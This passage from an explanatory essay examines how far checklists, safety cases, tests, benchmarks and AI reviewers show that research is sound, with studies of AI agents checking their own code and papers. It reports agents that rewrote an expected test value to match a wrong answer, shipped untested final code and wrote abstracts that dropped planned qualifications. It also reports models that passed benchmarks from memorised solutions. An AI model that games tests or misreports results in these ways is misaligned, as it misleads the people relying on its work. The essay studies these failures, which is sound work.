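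A promise to share data is an even weaker check. Many journals require a statement on whether other researchers can have the data, and authors can satisfy this by writing that they will supply it on request. Gabelica and colleagues (2022) tested such promises in papers published in January 2019 by the open-access publisher BioMed Central. They requested the data for 1,792 papers that had offered to share it. They received replies for only 254 papers and data for 122, or 6.8% of the total.

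The statement told readers little about whether they could get the data. The result does not mean that 93% of the data sets are missing or wrong, because some of the other researchers may have changed jobs, missed the email or distrusted a stranger's request. The journal could publish the offer without checking that it was real.

### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

Several large machine-learning conferences, which publish thousands of papers a year, now require authors to complete a reproducibility checklist. The questions include whether the paper states how the authors chose their settings and whether it gives error bars. NeurIPS, one of the largest, rejects a submission without review if the checklist is missing, but does not reject one simply because an answer is "no".

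Pineau and colleagues (2021) report that about three quarters of accepted NeurIPS papers linked to code in 2019, when the conference introduced its checklist, up from less than half the year before. The conference had also adopted a policy encouraging authors to submit code and organized a challenge in which other people tried to reproduce the papers, so the checklist was only one possible cause. Only about a third of reviewers said the checklist answers were useful for judging a paper.

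Magnusson and colleagues (2023) examined 10,405 responses to a similar checklist at language processing conferences. After the checklist was introduced, papers more often reported the settings and summary statistics it lists, which suggests that it reminded some authors to include them. Submissions with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. This may be because better papers have more "yes" answers, but authors who notice the pattern have a reason to tick "yes" in doubtful cases.

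Both studies rely largely on authors' own answers, just as Ontario's compliance figures relied on hospitals' own reports, so neither establishes how often a "yes" is true. An experiment at NeurIPS in 2024 came closer to doing so. Goldberg and colleagues (2024) offered authors an AI assistant that compared their checklist answers with the paper before submission, and authors used it on 234 papers. Over 70% of the authors who answered a survey found it useful, and a similar share said they would revise their paper or answers. These were volunteers describing what they intended to do, so the true effect may be smaller.

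Goldberg and colleagues also tried to fool the assistant, and found that made-up justifications for the answers raised its scores without improving the research. This weakness matters more for agents that write papers, because an agent can produce a justification for every item as easily as it produces the paper. A person could check whether the file mentioned in a justification exists, but the form was supposed to save people that step.

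### A complete safety document for an unsafe aircraft

Engineers also produce long documents to show that they have done the checking. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that fuel had most probably escaped and ignited on a hot air duct, and that the design had put fuel and heat too close together for decades.

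The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to operate. BAE Systems compiled it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. It was meant to find hazards like this one. According to Haddon-Cave, competent work on it would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss.

The document was finished, but BAE Systems had left a large share of the hazards marked as open or unclassified, often with only a vague note that they needed more work. It presented the work as complete at meetings with its customer without saying how many hazards were still open or unclassified. QinetiQ then signed off the safety case without reading the BAE Systems reports.

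The record listed these open hazards, but nobody acted on them. Haddon-Cave attributes much of this to a general belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People who start from that belief will treat the safety case as paperwork, and it will look much the same whether or not the aircraft is safe.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the people responsible for the aircraft write them. His review covers one disaster, and a safety case that leads engineers to fix a dangerous duct does not prompt a public inquiry. The review is therefore weak evidence of how often safety cases fail.

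### What separates the checklists that helped

The clearest successes share three features. Staff adapted the list to their own work, the list made people talk to each other while they could still change something, and someone other than the person ticking the boxes looked at what happened. The eight hospitals had all three, and Brown and colleagues' hospital raised observed compliance to 63% in the same way. Urbach and colleagues note that the other studies with large effects either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of lists, covering care from before the operation until discharge.

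Most of the disappointing cases lacked someone who checked the answers and could insist on changes. Ontario counted hospitals' own reports, *PLOS ONE* collected a form, BioMed Central journals printed a promise, and the Nimrod's independent adviser signed without reading. The Nature journals partly succeeded because their editors could insist, although the checklist involved no conversation within a team.

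This comparison is suggestive at best. The cases come from different fields and measure different things, from deaths to descriptions of animal housing. The successful hospitals had also agreed to take part, received outside support and often had more room to improve, any of which could explain the difference. No study described here randomly varied the three features to see which one matters. The interviews in Canada suggest that local adaptation can do harm when it removes the conversation.

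The ARRIVE trial is good evidence that requiring authors to fill in a form, without much other support, does little to improve their reporting. The Norwegian trial is good evidence that a surgical checklist can reduce complications when hospitals introduce it with care. The studies that compared ticked boxes with direct observation all found that the boxes overstated what teams had done, in some cases by a wide margin. A hospital that wants to know whether its teams use the checklist would learn more from watching 50 operations than from counting a year's completed forms.

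## What do passing tests and successful reruns show?

Tests avoid one weakness of checklists. A nurse can tick a box for a conversation that never took place, but a testing tool prints "passed" only after it has run the code and compared the output with an expected result. How much a pass shows depends on where the expected result came from.

### A test is only as good as its oracle

A test usually checks that the output equals an expected value, which the oracle supplies. Suppose a study's protocol requires keeping patients aged 18 or over, but the script contains the mistake described earlier and drops the 18-year-olds along with younger patients.

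```python
def eligible(ages):
    # Protocol: keep patients aged 18 or over
    return [age for age in ages if age > 18]   # should be >= 18

ages = [15, 18, 18, 40, 67]

def test_against_itself():
    expected = eligible(ages)
    assert eligible(ages) == expected          # passes

def test_against_protocol():
    assert eligible(ages) == [18, 18, 40, 67]  # fails
```

`test_against_itself` runs the function twice and compares the two results. It would also pass if the function returned an empty list or doubled everybody's age. It can fail only if the function crashes or returns different results for the same input. `test_against_protocol` fails because the function's result doesn't match a list that somebody worked out by hand from the protocol.

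Few programmers would write `test_against_itself` on purpose, but it is easy to write an equivalent. A programmer runs the function, sees `[40, 67]`, and pastes that into a test as the expected answer. This is called a snapshot test, and it is useful because it will fail if someone later changes the function's output by accident. But for a fault already present when the programmer took the snapshot, P(pass | unsound) is 1. The test will even fail when someone corrects the fault, and an agent told to make all tests pass might then restore it.

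A better oracle can be a written specification, an exact solution to a simple case, or an older program that people have reason to trust. Research code often has only a partial oracle, a property that any correct answer must have. For example, shuffling the patients should not change their average age. The faulty function above also passes that check, because it drops the 18-year-olds no matter how the patients are ordered.

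### Code coverage and the number of tests

Developers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code that its tests run. `test_against_itself` runs every line of the function, so its coverage is 100%.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, measured how well a test suite's coverage predicts how many faults it detects. They randomly drew 31,000 suites of 3 to 3,000 tests from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines. They then planted thousands of small faults in each program and counted how many each suite detected.

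Suites with higher coverage detected more faults, but they also contained more tests. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and detection was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage, which count the branches and conditions tested, predicted detection no better. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find undertested parts of a program, but not as a target.

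It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), a blog post about the paper, concluded that the number of tests has most of the predictive value. But Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), a group that included Holmes himself, had already disputed the method behind that conclusion in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. They argue that researchers should not hold the number of tests fixed, because doing so compares suites that developers would rarely write. In practice, developers raise coverage by adding tests. The group also cites a study of 250 Java projects in which Gopinath and colleagues found that coverage correlated strongly with fault detection and that the number of tests added nothing to the prediction.

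The dispute is about how informative high coverage is. Low coverage is informative on either view, because a test can't detect a fault in code it never runs.

### Mutation testing

The planted faults in these studies come from mutation testing, which measures a test suite much as seeded faults measure a reviewer. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a different constant or a missing function call. It then runs the whole suite on each copy, or mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. The share of mutants killed estimates how often the suite would catch small faults of that kind.

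Some mutants can't be killed because they behave exactly like the original. If a loop counts up from 0 and stops when the counter equals 10, changing the rule to "10 or more" makes no difference. No program can identify all of these equivalent mutants, so Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that every mutant the developers' full suite missed was equivalent. These made up 0.4% of the mutants in one program and 35% in another, and some were probably real faults that the suite failed to catch.

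The evidence that mutants are good substitutes for real faults is also mixed. Chen and colleagues describe a 2014 study of 357 real faults in which Just and colleagues found that killing mutants predicted the detection of real faults better than coverage did. In 2018, Papadakis and colleagues held the number of tests fixed, a method that Chen and colleagues criticize, and found that the correlation between killing mutants and detecting real faults became negligible to weak.

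Mutation testing can't correct a bad oracle. If the tool changes `>` to `>=` in the faulty function above, the snapshot test that expects `[40, 67]` fails and the tool records a kill, even though the mutant is the correct program. A perfect mutation score shows that the tests detect changes to the program. It is good evidence that the program is right only if the expected answers came from a source other than the program.

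### How well do agents check their own work?

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. AI judges located the point in each run when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the run up to that point and graded the solution with the benchmark's official tests, so they could compare the agent's own verdict with the official result.

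The agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs. Their checks found an error in 61% of the incorrect solutions and found none in 90% of the correct ones. Since the checks missed about 38% of the incorrect solutions and gave no usable result for a few, a pass has a diagnostic value of about 2.3. An attentive human reviewer's approval had a similar value in the planted-fault experiment, at least for the fault in the first file.

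Yet only 52% of the solutions that passed the agents' checks were correct. The tasks were hard, and the published rates imply that about 31% of the first complete solutions were right, so a pass raised the probability that a solution was correct from 31% to 52%. With the prior of 70% used earlier, the same pass would raise it to about 84%. These checks were not theater. The agents also repaired about half of the errors they detected, and their success rate rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last.

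Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined why agents' checks miss errors. Their agents wrote finite element programs, which calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. Six AI models each attempted 17 tasks five times in two agent setups, and could run and revise their code before submitting it. Of 926 submissions, 249 (about 27%) failed the independent benchmark checks. AI judges then classified what had gone wrong with the agents' own testing, often assigning a submission to more than one category.

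| Weakness in the agent's own checks | Share of the 249 wrong submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered too few cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted mesh |
| Checks were too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 accepted a solver because it had properties that every correct solver has |
| Tests and code shared an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in the same way in both |
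| Agent changed the test, or how it read the result, to fit the output | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong answer |
| Agent changed the code after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna's untested final version gave an impossible negative value |
| Assertions were too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring |

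The Kimi K3 material-parameter example is the closest to `test_against_itself`, because the code and the expected answer come from the same misreading. Thin testing was much more common. The general checks were partial oracles, and they failed in the same way as the shuffling check in the example above.

These shares describe only the wrong submissions. Agents with correct code may have tested it just as thinly, so the figures don't show how strongly any weakness predicts an error. The three AI judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 cases, and another model decided the rest.

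Hamdi and colleagues also found that writing code and writing tests are separate skills. Claude Fable 5.1 performed best at programming when models had one attempt and could not run anything, with 87.1% of its programs correct. But only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones chosen to challenge them, compared with 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's tests.

### A separate agent to write the tests

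One remedy is to have a different agent write the tests. Hamdi and colleagues paired Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, one as coder and the other as tester. The tester could run the program but not read its source code, kept its tests from one version to the next, and had to approve the final submission.

In one run, the coder's first version matched an exact solution for a simple case almost perfectly. The tester then tried other loads and meshes and found an error in one calculation, then another in a formula the program depended on. The final version passed the benchmark's checks and all 27 of the tester's.

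With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Fable as tester, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, compared with 70 for Astra alone in a single attempt. With the roles reversed, the gain was much smaller, from 74 to 75. The estimated chance of getting the same task right three times in a row rose more clearly, from 69% to 89% for Astra and from 79% to 85% for Fable. Neither model was tested alone with the ability to run its code, an ability that helped several other models a good deal. So some of the improvement may have come from running and revising the code, and it is unclear how much a separate tester adds.

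Sion and April (2026) isolated that question better in *Who Verifies the Builder?* An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small web services and tests for them. Another copy of the model, which had not seen the first agent's conversation or tests, then wrote more tests, working from the specification before reading the code. The researchers measured both sets of tests on 46 seeded faults and repeated the experiment five times.

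The builder's own tests caught about 85% of the faults on average, and the separate verifier's tests caught about 95%. The verifier caught 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder did, the builder caught one more often, and the two did equally well on the other 34.

The builder's code was always correct, but its tests left out some of the subtler requirements. For example, a customer who sends the same payment request twice should be charged only once. The service recognizes a repeated request by a key that belongs to the user, and one seeded fault attached the key to the login session instead. That fault shows up only if the same user repeats the request in a new session, which the builder never tested. Over five runs, the builder's tests never caught this fault or a similar one, while the verifier's tests caught them in six of ten chances.

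The builder never wrote a faulty program, so the experiment can't show whether a verifier who reads faulty code will accept its logic, or how often the verifier would have stopped a bad release.

The study showed that a check can also fail by rejecting correct work. The researchers' harness, the program that ran the tests, called every test without its arguments, so tests that needed arguments crashed on every program, including the correct one. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that had seemed invalid. Taken at face value, the verifier's results would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. When the researchers ran the tests properly, the number fell to 8, and when they also left out the tests that wrongly rejected correct behavior, it fell to 2.

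The builder had noticed the problem. In one run, it rejected the failures, explaining that the tests had been "called without their arguments", and left its code unchanged. The builder was right to consider that a failing test could be wrong, but an agent that does this too readily will dismiss real errors.

### Benchmarks with faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source projects, and developers of AI models long used it to measure programming ability. Each problem pairs a real bug report or request with tests that the human author's solution passes. A model solves the problem if its change passes them too.

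METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared SWE-bench's test results with the judgment of the software's maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before and would have merged only 68% of them, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI changes by 68%. Even after that adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

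Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, problems the tests were not meant to catch. The agents also had a single attempt with no feedback, while human authors usually revise their changes. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review, but its result shows that a change can pass the tests without being ready to merge.

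A failure on these tests seemed more reliable. Maintainers reviewed a small sample of failed changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change. But OpenAI found many faulty tests among the problems models struggled with most.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used any other name failed. In another, the description covered one bug in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

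These faults affect about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. The audit chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% figure should not be applied to the other 362. Three experts had already reviewed each of the benchmark's 1,699 candidate problems to remove exactly this kind of fault.

Models can pass a faulty test if they have memorized the answer. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions, which must have been in their training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and in its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Passing such a test is better evidence that the model has seen the solution than that it can program.

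OpenAI recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 faulty problems, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Many of the tests were again too strict. Others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the problems.

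OpenAI sells some of the models that these benchmarks rank, so it has a reason to blame the tests for failures. But a user of the forum LessWrong independently audited the whole set and, in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the problems unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate but still a large share for a benchmark that developers used to compare models.

### What a rerun excludes

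If a rerun reproduces the published numbers, nobody mistyped them, and the result did not depend on a manual step that the author forgot to mention. These problems are common. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic et al., 2022) ran more than 9,000 R scripts that researchers had shared with their data. Of these, 74% stopped with an error, and 56% still did after an automatic cleanup.

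A rerun also repeats every mistake in the code or data. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with public debt above 90% of GDP had average growth of -0.1%, and recalculating their spreadsheet would have given the same figure every time. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, obtained the spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five of the 20 countries. They also objected to how Reinhart and Rogoff had selected and weighted the data. They put the average at 2.2%, and most of the difference came from the selection and weighting.

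Sharing the spreadsheet still helped because it let someone else read the formula. Making a result easy to rerun may therefore be useful partly because it also makes the result easy to inspect.

An agent's rerun script also has to cover the step from the results to the paper. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, most unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment. A script that only regenerates the files would reproduce those numbers and leave the error in the paper. A script that also writes the numbers into the paper makes copying mistakes less likely, but it can still take a number from the wrong run.

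### How much does a second check add?

A second check helps most if it catches the errors the first one missed. Suppose 30 of 100 results are unsound and each of two checks misses 40% of them, about the rate at which the terminal agents missed their own errors. For simplicity, suppose also that all 70 sound results pass both checks.

If the two checks miss errors independently, the second misses 40% of the 12 unsound results that passed the first, which leaves 4.8. If both checks miss exactly the same errors, all 12 also pass the second.

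Errors often vary in how hard they are to find, which puts the result between these extremes. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each check misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each check misses 70%. The average is still 40%. But even if the two checkers never communicate, they will both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. In general:

share missed by both = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across errors

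| Relation between the two checks | Unsound results that pass both (of 30) | Diagnostic value of two passes | Confidence after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 4.8 | 6.25 | about 94% |
| Half the errors are easy, half are hard | 7.5 | 4 | about 90% |
| Both miss the same errors | 12 | 2.5 | about 85% |

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. The versions were reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict.

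Taking the majority answer from three independently written versions would still have prevented most wrong answers, but it would have left far more than if the versions had failed independently. The published counts imply that three randomly chosen versions would have given a wrong majority answer on about 37 inputs, compared with about 700 wrong answers for the average single version. If the failures had been independent, the majority would have been wrong on about one input.

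AI models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. The questions were mostly exam-style, so the rate could be different for errors in code or research.

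Sion and April also used GPT-5.5, a model from another company, as a verifier, and it caught fewer seeded faults than the second copy of Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task, and one pair of models is too few to show whether a different company's model is a better checker. In one of the three services, the builder's tests and the verifiers built on the same model each caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run, so those verifiers found no additional faults there.

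People lose independence more directly when they see each other's answers. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these. For 3,296 of them, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the expected answer. Another 36, or 1%, had an independent check, and the rest had an incomplete one or none.

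Where the double-check was mandatory, the odds of a medication error were 11% lower with a check than without, a difference that could easily be chance. Where it was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds were 29% lower, which is unlikely to be chance. Nurses who choose to double-check may be more careful anyway, or may pay more attention to a check they asked for. With only 36 independent checks, the study can't show whether mandatory checks would have worked if they had been independent. Each double-check took about 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

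A team can measure what a second check adds by giving both checkers the same work with planted faults, hiding each checker's results from the other, and counting the faults that both miss. If each checker misses 12 of 30 faults and 11 of those are the same, the second check catches only one fault that the first missed. The team would then do better to replace the second check with a different kind than to add a third of the same kind.

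## How can every check pass when the research question is wrong?

Tests, reruns and traced numbers all take the research question as given. A question is mis-posed if even a correct answer would not bear on what the researchers wanted to know. The code for such a study can still be free of bugs. A rerun can match the paper to the last digit whether or not the question was well posed, so a match is no evidence that it was.

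### Four kinds of mis-posed question

Suppose researchers want to know whether an app helps children read. They could go wrong in at least four ways even if their code has no mistakes.

| What goes wrong | How it could happen with the app |
|---|---|
| The artefact tests a different statement from the claim | The claim is that the app helps children who start using it. The script compares children who have used it for two years with children who don't use it, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. |
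| The design fixes the answer in advance | The researchers enroll only children who already read perfectly, so nobody can improve. |
| The measure does not stand for what the researchers take it to stand for | The researchers count how many words from the app's own lessons each child recognizes, and call this reading ability. |
| The same source supplies both the truth and the labels being judged | The researchers test how well the app grades children by comparing its grades with a school database that the app filled in. |

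These failures can overlap. In every row, even independently written code would probably give the same figures if its author followed the same plan. Somebody has to compare the plan with its purpose to notice the problem.

### Five studies that a reviewer could reproduce in full

Ko Fujimura of Otsuma Women's University in Japan let an AI agent choose its own research question, carry out the study and write the paper. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five consecutive runs, numbered 014 to 018. The instructions set no field and only suggested societal problems that the agent could study with open data.

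The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, had to write at least twelve candidate questions and put each through six checks. One check was explicitly meant to exclude questions whose answer was fixed in advance by definitions or by how the data came about.

Two other AI models took part in each run. Before the study, a critic (GPT-6 Astra) commented on the agent's five best candidates. After the first draft, a reviewer from another model family (Claude Opus 5.5) worked on a copy of the paper and its records. It ran the script that regenerates every number, table and figure, checked that the plans came before the results, and searched for earlier work. The agent then had two hours to revise.

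The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in all five drafts and scored each one 5 out of 5 for verifiability. In run 018, the regenerated paper matched the submitted one byte for byte. Yet the reviewer asked for major revisions to four of the five drafts, and its main objections were about what the numbers meant.

In run 014, an agent asked whether satellite data can reveal where tree cover in the United States changed within a year. The data were embeddings, lists of numbers that an AI model produces to summarize a year of observations of one patch of land. On the critic's advice, the agent stopped judging the embeddings by how smoothly they changed over time and instead counted false alarms and misses on held-out data. It then tested some corrections to the change scores, but they did not consistently help. The reviewer objected that the scores had contained little to correct, so this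 result was largely predictable.

In run 015, the agent studied weather forecasts. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting points and can publish, for each place, the share of runs in which the temperature passes a threshold. The agent asked how much one can learn from these figures about the chance that several places pass the threshold together. If two towns each have a 40% chance of passing it, the chance that both do can be anything from 0 to 40%. Publishing more statistics can narrow that range but never widen it.

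The critic made this point before the study, and the agent agreed that the narrowing was a mathematical consequence rather than a finding, but kept the question anyway. The reviewer's main objection was that much of the result followed from exact mathematical properties of the 50 forecast runs. The direction of the narrowing was known in advance, but its size in real forecasts was still worth measuring.

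Run 016 studied how the mix of crops on Swiss farms changes from year to year. The agent first planned to calibrate and validate its method with the same classified crop map. The critic objected that both steps would share the map's errors, so the agent switched to farmers' declarations of what they grow. But it then simulated repeated checks of selected places and took both the check labels and the true answer from those declarations, so a simulated check could never be wrong.

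In that simulation, revisiting the same places each year gave much smaller errors than choosing new ones. Sampling theory predicts this when most fields change little. Guessing that nothing had changed did better than either.

The last two runs used the US National Wetlands Inventory, a government map. In run 017, the agent studied how the placement of training points affects whether a model finds small wetlands. The critic pointed out that the inventory's boundaries nearly revealed the answer, and the agent added a control that placed the points from images alone. The reviewer then found that the draft's abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results.

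In run 018, the agent asked whether embeddings help to match wetlands with similar water regimes. At the critic's urging, it measured what the embeddings add to public data on terrain, surface water and drainage. It also planned a control in which it shuffled the embeddings to remove any useful information. The shuffled embeddings changed the result as much as the real ones did. The agent had written a rule for qualifying its finding in such a case, but its abstract reported the gain without the qualification. The reviewer's objection to this omission was the only one of its 40 across the five runs that it rated critical.

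The wetland objections differ from the others because the planned controls and conditions had already exposed the weakness, and the agent wrote an abstract that ignored them. Anyone who compared the abstract with the records could catch this. In the tree-cover, weather and crop studies, the records were consistent with the paper, so the reviewer had to think about what the study could have found.

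The agent accepted 29 of the 40 objections in full and the other 11 in part. After revising run 018, it reported that it had not established any gain from the embeddings. The final wetland papers also state that the studies measured agreement with the inventory, not conditions in the field. This limits the claim to what the measure represents but leaves the practical question unanswered.

Two models from other families, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed each final paper twice without access to the data or code. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the main answer "partly" predictable from the design. They gave the papers average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. "Partly" is mild criticism, since many useful studies confirm what people expected, and a result tends to look more predictable after reading it.

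Five runs with one research model are a small sample, and only AI models have judged the papers so far, though Fujimura plans a human evaluation. The reviewer that had the records never saw the final versions, and its rerun used the agent's own code. Fujimura decided to count the pilot (run 014) after seeing three later results, then skipped the last planned run. Claude Opus 5.5 managed the runs, reviewed the agent's drafts and drafted Fujimura's own paper. The runs are still good evidence that a fully reproducible study can have a largely predetermined answer, because one clear case is enough for that, but they can't show how common such studies are.

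### When the people who posed the question grade the answer

In Fujimura's runs, the agent chose the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead used questions that experts had already found worth asking. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original authors, who had worked on the same questions for months, then graded the agents' papers.

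They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help and supplied code for every result. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments.

One of the questions required a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The agent could inspect the model's internal workings and choose its approach, but it had to show why the approach depended on this kind of model. It tried several internal signals, none of which worked, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Its experiments showed only that these particular signals had failed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference a "huge leap", although he praised the paper's honesty about its limitations.

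The other question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and measured the trait mainly by the share of words that came from a fixed list. David Africa, one of the original authors, called this measure weak and potentially circular. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words even if it has not become more cheerful in any broader sense.

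AI reviewers had raised much of this while the agents were still working. One asked how a fixed word list could distinguish a wordy answer from an answer on a different topic. Another noted that six failed statistics do not prove that nothing works. But these objections were mixed in with many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A well-posed question became a poor one during the work. Africa observed that each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, it moved on to a narrower and duller one.

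The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. This does not show that it could tell good research from bad, because both papers deserved rejection, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same.

The study covers two questions and five runs, two of them pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the team had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself without people. The agents also had to hand in something, which may have pushed one of them toward its sweeping negative claim. But a rerun of the detector question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results, and the graders' objections are specific enough for other experts to check.

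### Valid proofs of a different statement

The proof-checking program Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, but a person or an AI must first translate the proof into Lean's own language. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines what can go wrong in that translation.

In one test, researchers gave ChatGPT a true statement about the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, with a false proof that factored it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). ChatGPT was supposed to write the false proof in Lean, but it used the correct factorization, and Lean accepted the result. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

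Bastounis and colleagues mainly examine OpenAI's announced proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. They compared parts of OpenAI's paper for human readers with the corresponding parts of its Lean code and found that some intermediate results differ.

One of these results concerns *N*, an operation that takes the derivative of a function in a fixed direction. Undoing it turns a function *F* into *N*⁻¹*F*, and the proof needs to limit how large *N*⁻¹*F* and its derivatives can get. Write ‖*F*‖ₘ for the largest absolute value that *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *m* reaches. The two versions are:

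OpenAI's paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* × ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄

OpenAI's Lean code: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* × ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

*C* and *K* are constants that do not depend on *F*. The paper needs four extra derivatives of *F* and the Lean code needs five because their proofs differ. Both proofs break *F* into waves, and undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave in proportion to its frequency *k*. With four extra derivatives, the terms shrink like 1/*k*³, which is fast enough for their sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a sum whose terms shrink like 1/*k*⁴, which requires one more derivative.

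The Lean inequality is weaker than the paper's. For example, when *m* = 0 and *F* = sin(2π*ny*)/(2π*n*)⁴, where *n* is a whole number, none of *F*'s first four derivatives exceeds 1, but its fifth reaches 2π*n*. For *n* = 1,000, the paper's inequality limits *N*⁻¹*F* to *C*, while the Lean inequality limits it only to about 6,283 × *K*.

Lean has therefore verified the second inequality but not the first. The first may well be true, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, which evidently doesn't need the sharper inequality. They found the mismatch by comparing the paper with the Lean result that seemed closest to it. The mismatch matters most to mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument or reuse that step, because Lean has not verified that step.

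A mismatch between a paper's definition and its Lean translation can be more serious. Suppose an author defines *n* as the smallest whole number for which some equation has no solution, sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. If the equation always has a solution, no such *n* exists, and *r* is meaningless. But the standard Lean function for finding the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives *r* the value 1, and Lean accepts the remark as a theorem about a number that the author never defined.

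Bastounis and colleagues use examples of this kind to show that no program can decide, for every definition of this type, whether the number exists. This would be true even of a program that could solve the halting problem, the unsolvable task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. Therefore no AI can both translate every meaningful text faithfully and recognize every text it should refuse to translate.

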